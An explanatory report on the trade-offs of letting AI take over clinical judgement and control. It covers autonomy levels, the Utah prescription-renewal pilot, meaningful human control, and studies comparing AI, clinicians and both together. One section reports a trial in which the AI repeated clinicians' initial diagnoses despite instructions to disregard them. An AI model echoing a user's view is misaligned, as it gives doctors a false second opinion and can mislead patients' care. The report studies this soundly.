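# Trade-offs of displacing human judgement and control in AI-guided clinical decisions

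## How AI takes part in clinical decisions

Clinical decision-making means working out what is wrong with a patient and choosing what to do about it. Until recently a person, usually a doctor, made nearly all of these decisions. Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems now involved are advisory. They read a scan or a set of notes, and a clinician decides how to interpret the result. A few systems act without a clinician approving each case.

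Doctors have taken up AI advice quickly. In November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that more than half of US physicians use AI every day, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors. Whether AI should also make decisions is much more contested, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of a decision is involved.

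### One decision, step by step

A woman of 60 comes to a clinic with a swollen, painful calf. The clinician first gathers information by asking when the swelling began, whether she has had surgery or a long flight, and what medicines she takes, and then examines the leg. These facts suggest several diagnoses. A clot in a deep vein is the dangerous one, because a piece can break off and lodge in the lungs, but a torn muscle or a skin infection can look much the same. So the clinician chooses tests, perhaps a blood test and then an ultrasound scan.

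If the scan shows a clot, the clinician chooses a treatment, normally an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting and therefore makes bleeding more likely. The right drug and dose depend on the patient's kidney function, her other medicines and how she feels about the risk of bleeding. The clinician then signs a prescription, a pharmacist fills it, and the patient takes the first tablet. Over the following months, someone has to watch for bleeding and decide when to stop the treatment.

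Real cases are less orderly than this. A test result can make the clinician reconsider the diagnosis, and a bleed in the third week can make them reconsider the drug. Separating the steps is still useful because AI can be used at any of them and an early mistake affects the later ones. If a history-taking program never asks about the flight, even a very good diagnostic program will work from the wrong facts. The amount handed over also varies widely, from software that only reads the ultrasound to software that handles most of the case by also sending the prescription and scheduling the check-ups.

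### Judgement, control and degrees of autonomy

At each step the clinician exercises judgement and control, both of which an AI might take over. Judgement means forming an opinion about what is wrong with a patient or what should be done. Control is the power to approve, change or stop an action before it affects the patient, or to reverse it afterwards.

The same person usually has both judgement and control, but it is possible to have one with little of the other. A doctor who signs fifty AI-drafted prescriptions in ten minutes controls whether each one is issued but exercises very little judgement. Studying a case carefully the day after an irreversible treatment involves plenty of judgement, but by then the doctor has almost no control over the treatment.

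An advisory AI gives its output to a clinician, who makes the decision. An autonomous AI produces output that takes effect without a clinician approving that case first. Human review is a clinician's check of an AI's output on an individual case, before or after it takes effect, so an autonomous AI can still be subject to review. For example, a clinic could let an AI renew prescriptions immediately and have a doctor check each renewal the next morning, though the patient may already have taken the drug by then.

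Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide this range into five levels. Applied to the swollen calf, they look roughly like this:

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the AI might do for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Find the guideline on leg clots |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend an anticoagulant for her |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription, which goes nowhere until a clinician authorises it |
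| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Send the prescription itself, within limits that people set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Run her treatment over months and adapt it as her condition changes |

Liu and Liu draw the line between advisory and autonomous AI between levels A2 and A3, and call it the delegation boundary. They assign a level to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, not to a product, so the same software could be autonomous when it renews a prescription for blood pressure tablets and advisory when it suggests starting an anticoagulant. They do not assume that every system should move to a higher level, since A1 or A2 may remain appropriate for a task. The scheme is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say that independent evaluators still need to check whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

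### How to tell whether an AI is right

The main measures of accuracy for software that gives a yes-or-no result are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears.

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have the disease, and suppose its sensitivity and its specificity are both 90%.

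| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| AI clears | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 people whom the AI flags are ill, or about one in twelve. Its all-clear is far more reliable, with 891 right out of 892. These proportions depend on how common the disease is among the patients as well as on the software. In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the same AI would flag 270 ill people and 70 healthy ones, so nearly four flags in five would be right. A single accuracy figure does not show these differences. In the first group, a program that cleared everybody would be correct 99% of the time, against 90% for the AI, yet it would miss every ill person.

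Developers can usually raise sensitivity by making the software quicker to flag, but this produces more false alarms. The harm each error does depends on whether the AI advises or decides. If it advises, a clinician spends time on the 99 false alarms but, by looking at every case, may also find the one ill person whom the AI cleared. If it decides, the 99 healthy people go straight on to further tests or treatment, and the ill person goes home.

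Large language models (LLMs) are harder to score. An LLM is an AI that answers questions and reasons in ordinary language, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, then to answer questions and work through problems. An LLM told about the swollen calf can ask about the flight, list possible diagnoses, suggest the scan and draft the prescription, so a single system can contribute to every step of the decision. It can also state something false as fluently as something true, and it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

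Researchers often test LLMs with vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. Vignettes give the doctor and the AI the same facts, have an answer that experts agreed on beforehand, and put nobody at risk. But whoever wrote the vignette has already gathered the information and removed most of what doesn't matter. A model may therefore do very well on vignettes and still fail when a real patient forgets to mention a relevant fact, such as a recent flight.

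Some studies use actors as patients, which brings the tests somewhat closer to real medical practice. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol describes one such study with 150 case scenarios. The AI did better than specialist clinicians on 30 of 32 tasks, but Topol cautions that the set-up does not represent real practice.

### Autonomous devices that came before chatbots

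Medicine was using autonomous systems years before anyone proposed handing decisions to an LLM. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year, without a doctor interpreting the images. In the study of 900 patients that supported the authorisation, sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 90%. The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared competitors. Topol notes that people can have this kind of screening at a grocery store.

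Automated insulin delivery goes further because the software acts on the body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the flow from an insulin pump every few minutes. The FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. The American Diabetes Association now recommends automated delivery as the preferred method for people with type 1 diabetes.

The eye software takes over judgement on one question and leaves treatment to a specialist. The insulin system takes over control of individual doses, hundreds of times a day, at a pace no clinician could match, but a clinician prescribes the system and the patient can suspend the automation. Both do a narrow job that testers can measure against a clear standard. A panel of experts can grade the same photographs, and testers can check glucose readings against a target range. An LLM that took over the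 case of the swollen calf would have a much wider job, and no single number would show whether it had done it well.

### The dispute over who should decide

The main US medical bodies want AI to stay in a supporting role. At the American Medical Association (AMA) annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". They also opposed letting health plans replace a physician's review with autonomous AI when deciding whether to cover treatment.

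According to the AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence and for making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. But the framework also says it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today. It accepts that some work may move to other staff, to patients or to technology, without specifying which tasks.

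The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, takes a similar position. In June 2024 it announced a policy paper opposing the replacement of physicians' decision-making (ACP, 2024), and ecancer reported its recommendation that AI be "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". A position statement in the college's August 2026 ethics paper asks that physicians' use of AI promote their independent clinical judgement and not replace it (RheumNow, *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice*, 2026).

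Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes a 2026 opinion article in the medical journal JAMA. The article predicts that autonomous AI will be better than doctors at some cognitive tasks by 2030 and warns that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine.

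Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The AMA and the ACP represent doctors, whose work would change, and EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* points out that the JAMA authors include a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. The JAMA prediction is about performance on particular tasks, which trials can test, while Whyte's reply is about what else patients get from a doctor, which a trial that counted only correct diagnoses would not measure.

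### What physicians and patients say they accept

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the largest recent survey of US physicians on the subject, is mostly about use of AI. It covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The headline figure of 81% is for "awareness or use" of AI, so it includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The share who used at least one AI application in their work was 72%, up from 48% in 2024.

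Most of that work supports clinical decisions only indirectly. Physicians most often used AI to summarize research and standards of care (39%), while only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Physicians expect AI's role to grow. When the AMA asked how AI might affect burnout, 70% chose the answer that it would offload or replace some clinical tasks. Most (85%) also wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, bringing AI into their practice.

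There is less evidence on views about autonomy itself. Sermo, a company that runs an online physician community and sells survey research, polled 116 US clinicians on 30 July 2026 and published the results as *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*. Of those polled, 99% agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

Respondents were split on whether AI recommendations should ever go directly to patients without a physician's review. Review every time was the choice of 42%, while 49% would skip it only for low-risk or very specific cases and 9% would skip it in most situations. Although a majority would let some recommendations reach patients unreviewed, EMARKETER's report on the same poll says no respondent wanted AI to handle routine clinical decisions without physician oversight.

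These figures need some caution. Sermo collected every answer within five hours, and its "physicians" include nurse practitioners and physician assistants. With 116 people, chance could shift a result near 50% by about nine points in either direction. That would not alter the near-unanimity on final authority, but it could change the exact split on review.

Many people seem willing to let AI make clinical judgements as long as a clinician keeps control. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup poll in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them.

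A clinician's ability to overrule an AI is useful only if the clinician would notice a wrong decision and change it in time. When the AI only advises, the clinician can benefit from its accuracy and still reject its advice. When the AI decides, care may become faster, cheaper or more accurate, but the clinician intervenes late or not at all. Comparing the two arrangements requires knowing what patients gain and lose when a person stops deciding, and how much of the gain they could have had from advice alone.

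## Set out which judgement and which control would pass to the AI

Handing a clinical decision to an AI transfers particular judgements and powers to act, which a label such as "decision support" does not identify. A clinic can identify them by listing the steps in the decision. For each step, it should record who forms the opinion, who can stop the action, whether that person can intervene before the action takes effect or only afterwards, and what information and how much time they have.

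A description of the decision chain should at least separate an opinion from the act that follows it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. When software reads a breast X-ray, the prediction might be an 8% chance of cancer and the recommendation to call the woman back. The decision is somebody's agreement to call her back, and the execution is sending the letter. A hospital could let an AI predict and recommend for years without letting it execute decisions.

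### A prescription renewal, link by link

In one well-documented case, Utah began a pilot in early 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The chain below follows the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

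| Link | Who forms the opinion | Who can stop it, and when | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match patient and drug | AI | A physician takes over if records show a newer prescription | Identity check, photo of the label or bottle, pharmacy dispensing record |
| Decide whether the drug still suits the patient | AI | The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the AI refers complex cases to one | The patient's answers about benefit, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness |
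| Send the prescription | AI, and a physician in phases 1 and 2 | A physician: before sending in phase 1, afterwards in phase 2, afterwards and only for a sample in phase 3 | The AI's log of the case |
| Dispense the drug | Pharmacist | The pharmacist, before the patient receives it | Pharmacy records, and a notice that an AI produced the renewal |

Phase 1 covers the first 250 patients and phase 2 the next 1,000. In phase 3, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

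The information column deserves as much attention as the others, because a physician who sees only what the AI saw can catch faulty reasoning but cannot notice a missing fact. For example, a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but it does not reliably show the blood test that found failing kidneys or the hospital note recording that the drug was stopped last month.

Critics of the pilot wanted the AI to have the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended encouraging this but not requiring it, partly because ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. In primary care, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and most states let pharmacists give some refills based on dispensing history alone. The Office conceded that national data on the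 depth of such reviews are limited, and that a full record matters most in long-term illness. Its comparison therefore supports only the claim that the AI may know no less than some of the people who now handle renewals.

### Four combinations of judgement and control

Two more examples will recur alongside the renewal. In the first, a radiologist reads a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, to decide whether she needs further tests. The second is a choice between treatments for a dressmaker who has had surgery for breast cancer. Chemotherapy would lower the chance of the cancer returning but might leave her fingers permanently numb. A milder treatment would spare her hands but leave a somewhat higher risk of the cancer returning.

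The table below takes the position of the clinician who would otherwise have made the decision.

| | Control kept | Control displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement kept | An oncologist uses an AI summary of the evidence, then thinks through the cancer treatments with the patient | A physician studies each renewal after the AI has sent it (Utah's phase 2) |
| Judgement displaced | A radiologist confirms the AI's reading of a mammogram after barely looking at the images | The AI renews prescriptions and no physician looks at most of them (Utah's phase 3) |

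Each example could move to another cell if the AI were used differently. The mammogram belongs in the top left cell if the radiologist reads the images before opening the AI's result, and in the bottom right if the hospital posts the AI's all-clear letters automatically. The AI's treatment plan moves to the bottom left if an oncologist signs it at the end of a long clinic.

The arrangement in the bottom left cell is the most likely to mislead. No clinician has thought the case through, so the AI's errors reach the patient much as they would if it acted alone. Yet patients and managers will count the result as a human decision, because the AI is officially advisory.

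*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how software can take over a pathologist's judgement. An AI that classifies bone marrow cells may give a 52% probability that a cell is a plasma cell, the type doctors count to diagnose the blood cancer multiple myeloma. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist cannot tell that the result was close to a coin toss, though it could contribute to a diagnosis that leads to chemotherapy. Time pressure and the authority of an approved product add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output. Gitau recommends showing the AI's confidence, making disagreement easy, and allowing the AI to leave doubtful cells unclassified so that an expert has to look at them.

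A signature is poor evidence that anyone exercised judgement. Drug Topics (2026) reported that a Utah renewal carries the name of a Doctronic physician, which identifies who authorised the drug but not how closely that person read the case. Agreement rates, which Doctronic must report to the state, are also ambiguous, because a physician who agrees with the AI 99% of the time may be checking an excellent system or may not be checking at all. The time spent on each case, and whether reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, are better clues.

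Official descriptions can also obscure this point. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, state senator Kirk Cullimore said the pilot ensures that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". That could be true of phase 1, if the physicians read the cases. In phase 3 as planned, physicians would give no opinion on at least nine in ten of the renewals that the AI does not refer to them.

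If each dose is classified separately, an automated insulin pump belongs in the bottom right cell, yet a clinician considered the particular patient before prescribing it within set limits. The pump's unsigned doses may therefore have received more clinical thought than a decision that a clinician signs off as one of fifty in ten minutes.

Limits set in advance can therefore provide some of the control that people expect from case-by-case approval. Utah restricts automatic renewal to a list of about 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But unlike the pump's limits, which are suited to one patient, Utah's list applies to everybody, so an unusual patient can take a permitted drug and still be a bad candidate for automatic renewal.

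### When a person can still prevent the harm

Approval before action is the only kind of human control that can prevent immediate and irreversible harm. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and advises fluids and an antibiotic. Following that advice could be fatal for a patient with kidney failure that the software has no record of. A clinician who knows the patient can refuse it. However, requiring approval delays treatment for everyone, including the patients for whom the AI was right.

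Under supervision, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. This works if the harm develops slowly enough, someone notices it, and the means of stopping it are at hand. A physician who reviews a renewal the next morning can phone a patient whose blood pressure tablet is making her dizzy, with little harm done, but a call cannot undo a bleed in the brain of a patient on an anticoagulant. Utah's agreement calls the phase 2 review "retrospective", while the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) places it "soon after" the prescription. How much control the physician keeps depends on whether that means hours or weeks.

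Later audits mainly protect future patients by exposing patterns of error, which a small sample may miss. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and gets 10 wrong. Physicians who check a random 10% of the renewals have about a 35% chance of missing all ten errors, and the chance rises to about 60% if they check 5%. These figures assume that they recognise every error they see.

How much harm an audit can prevent also depends on the decision. A radiologist who finds a missed cancer on a stored mammogram a week later can call the woman back with only a week lost, but if the audit comes a year later, the cancer may have spread. If a patient receives chemotherapy she did not need, an audit the next day may already be too late to spare her all of its effects.

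Even approval in advance can miss harm that builds up slowly. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal can look reasonable even after the treatment as a whole has stopped making sense. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. Those approvals address sudden errors better than slow drift. The plan also includes periodic visits to a physician, which are a more relevant safeguard against drift.

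In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed different controls for different drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For two anticoagulants and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and pass any positive answer to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and then twice a year. The questions are meant to detect danger before the next supply, while the visits allow a physician to check whether the treatment is still appropriate.

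### Meaningful human control

We need a test of control other than a signature, because people can sign without exercising judgement and a good deal of human thought can go into a dose that nobody signs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed the best-known test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed it for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may lack the information, options or understanding to make a difference. They also argue that control does not require a person to approve each act, and that designers can strengthen it by restricting where a system operates, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

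They set two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people it acts for. Getting the right answer is not sufficient. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

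Tracking requires an AI that ranks the dressmaker's treatments to base the ranking partly on what matters to her. A tester could enter her case twice, once saying that she fears numb fingers above all and once saying that she would accept them for a small gain in survival. If the ranking doesn't change, the system is not tracking that reason, however accurate its survival estimates are. The clinic must also specify whose reasons count, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. For example, an AI that favoured the hospital's cheapest drug would be tracking the hospital's reasons rather than the dressmaker's.

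Tracing can fail here without anyone being careless. The developers may know that the AI ranks treatments by survival alone and assume that oncologists will allow for side effects. The oncologist may assume that the ranking already includes them. Together they have the required understanding, but no single person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

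These conditions are influential but not a settled standard. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found tracing in 17 of the records it analysed and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) raises a deeper objection, which is that both conditions rely on reasons, and reasons often fail to single out one best option. Longer expected survival is a good reason to choose chemotherapy, but so is the use of her hands a good reason to refuse it, and there may be no correct way to weigh the two. An AI that must produce a ranking will apply some weighting anyway. Its explanation that it chose chemotherapy "because it lowers the risk of recurrence" would be true but would leave out why that reason outweighed her hands. Kozlovski's example is a doctor who has to say why patient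 A received an organ when patient B had an equally defensible claim, and who is only passing on the system's verdict if they can't answer.

One remedy Kozlovski considers is for the AI to detect such cases and leave them to a person. But the AI would be much less useful if such cases were common, as they may well be in cancer care. It could still set out the likely results of each treatment without ranking them. The objection is much weaker for renewing a blood pressure tablet that works and causes no side effects, where there is usually one sensible answer. This is a reason to consider handing over renewals before treatment choices, even if an AI could predict the results of both equally well.

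## Compare the AI alone, the clinician alone and the two together

Whether an AI should take over a decision also depends on how often it is right compared with whoever would otherwise decide. To measure this, a study needs three tests, or arms, on the same cases: the AI alone, the clinician alone, and the clinician with the AI's help. Many studies include only two.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 cases correctly alone and 82 with an AI's advice. The advice helps, but we can't tell what the doctor adds without knowing how the AI would do alone. If the AI would get 78 right, the two together are better than either. If it would get 87 right, involving the doctor leads to five fewer correct diagnoses.

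*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it "human augmentation" when a pair outperforms the human alone, and "human-AI synergy" when it outperforms the better of its two members. Augmentation is easy with a good AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a person can improve just by copying a more accurate AI every time, and that it is then unclear why the person is involved, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

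A clinic considering an advisory AI needs to know whether clinicians do better with it than without it (augmentation). If the clinic is choosing between an advisory AI and an autonomous one, it needs to compare the clinician and AI together with the AI alone. Many studies instead compare the AI with an unaided clinician. This makes autonomy look better than it should, because the realistic alternative is now often a clinician who also has AI.

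### The case for leaving the clinician out

The JAMA opinion article of August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, makes the best-known case that human review may worsen care. Its authors are the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
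2. When an AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it is also better than the two together, so adding a human lowers performance.
3. Results from tests, most of which used simulated cases, will carry over to real care.
4. So nobody should assume that human review helps, and as AI improves, review will probably do harm.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports two explanations from Emanuel and his co-authors for the damage. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it. In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel said that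 doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors, and that a correction is more likely to be a mistake as the AI improves.

The article limits its claim to cognitive work, which excludes surgery and childbirth. It also excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians (epocrates, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*, 2026).

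The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* details the authors' commercial ties: Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, Neal Khosla runs the AI primary-care company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai would benefit directly from the regulatory change the authors propose. These ties are a reason to check the studies behind the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

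### How AI compares with unaided physicians

Some of the comparisons that the JAMA paper cites put the doctors at a disadvantage. In 159 simulated consultations with actors as patients, physician assessors rated Google's conversational system AMIE well above primary care physicians at drawing out a patient's complaint (97% favourable against 50%). But the doctors had to question the actors by live text chat, which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes was unfamiliar to them. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet access.

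One of the cited studies, a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes, did involve real patients. Those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Adjusting a dose towards a glucose target is a narrow task, much like the insulin pump's.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test of diagnosis in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They randomly selected 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each visit, OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians listed likely diagnoses from the written record so far. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows how often the lists from the model and from each senior physician included the exact diagnosis or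 one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

On arrival, the AI led the better physician by nine patients out of 76. By admission the lead had shrunk to two, which could easily be chance. The AI was therefore most useful when information was scarce, which is also when a correct guess can save the most time. But the comparison involved only two physicians in one hospital. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, added that the task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency decisions often concern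 how urgent a case is and where the patient should go, rather than the exact diagnosis.

The same paper reports a more dramatic result for treatment. On five vignettes about what to do next, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference sources. This gap is harder to interpret, partly because the physicians' scores came from an earlier trial. The Substack article *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* argues that the difference cannot be cleanly attributed to a better model. A score of 34% for practising doctors also suggests that the marking scheme rewarded points that doctors don't normally write down. On "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider, the model had no significant advantage over physicians.

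However, epocrates reports that a meta-analysis pooling the results of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, and that Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That seems reasonable. The studies that favoured AI also used models that have since been replaced, so they probably understate what AI can now do.

An AI with high average accuracy can also make rare but serious errors. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test of 31 LLMs on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's scores on tests of medical knowledge only moderately predicted its safety. An advisory AI that makes such errors might still be useful to a doctor who can recognise a dangerous suggestion. For an autonomous AI, the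 number and severity of these errors matter more than average accuracy.

Good evidence supports the claim that AI matches or beats unaided physicians at diagnosing written cases. The evidence is weaker for images and for the diagnoses that are most dangerous to miss.

### What happens when a clinician joins the AI

The result that started much of this debate is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a study from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone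 scored 92%.

That last figure comes from three runs through the cases, and the estimated 16-point advantage over the unaided physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians had no such help and more than a quarter of them had used an LLM at most once.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) tried to improve the collaboration without improving the model. They used the same six vignettes with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. The AI and the clinician each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others saw it afterwards.

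Clinicians scored 75% unaided, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of nearly 90%. Its results were not significantly different from the pairs', but they came from only 30 answers, too few to rule out that the AI alone was modestly better.

Few other studies have all three arms. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* compares eight studies, and only three of them do: the 2024 trial, another trial by Goh and colleagues, from 2025, on treatment decisions, and a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues on difficult published cases. The table includes these three and Everett and colleagues' trial.

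| Study | Clinician alone | Together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

In every row, the clinician and AI together score between the clinician alone and the AI alone. They trail the AI by anywhere from 16 points to less than one, so the accuracy lost by keeping a clinician varies widely. In Everett and colleagues' trial, giving clinicians the AI's advice achieved most of the improvement that letting the AI decide would have. The way the AI and the clinician worked together may explain much of the difference from the 2024 result, since the cases were the same and the unaided scores were almost identical, although the later participants also had more experience with LLMs.

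A second opinion raised clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

### When the AI copies the clinician

Everett and colleagues found signs that AI can defer to clinicians, the reverse of the common worry that clinicians will defer to AI. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it was given the clinician's answer first. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard that answer. They call this anchoring and connect it with LLMs' tendency to agree with users, which developers can reinforce when they train models on the answers people prefer.

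The sample was small, with 29 cases in each group, and the researchers decided to look for the effect only after the trial. Even so, a doctor who types "I think this is a torn muscle, do you agree?" may get a second opinion that mostly repeats their own, and feel more confident as a result. It is safer for software to record the AI's answer before showing the AI what the doctor thinks.

Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, across 52 clinical studies, teams did better when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they formed an opinion beforehand.

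If an AI is more accurate than the clinician, anything that makes the clinician follow it more closely will raise the score, including not thinking about the case. A higher score therefore does not show that the clinician would notice when the AI was wrong, and researchers have to plant errors in the AI's output to find that out. This may also be why the result seems to contradict the usual advice that clinicians should form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output.

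### What the pooled studies show

The JAMA paper relies heavily on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The meta-analysis reports its results in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the unaided human | +0.64 |
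| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |

On average, the pairs achieved augmentation but not synergy. The bottom row supports the JAMA argument, and the effect is not small. However, in experiments where the AI was better than the human, the pair still beat the unaided human by 0.74, so a hospital that cannot legally let an AI act alone would have no reason to stop using it.

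How far this applies to medicine is less certain, because only some of the experiments were medical and many of the participants were students or online workers doing tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Results also varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its answer and a human then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

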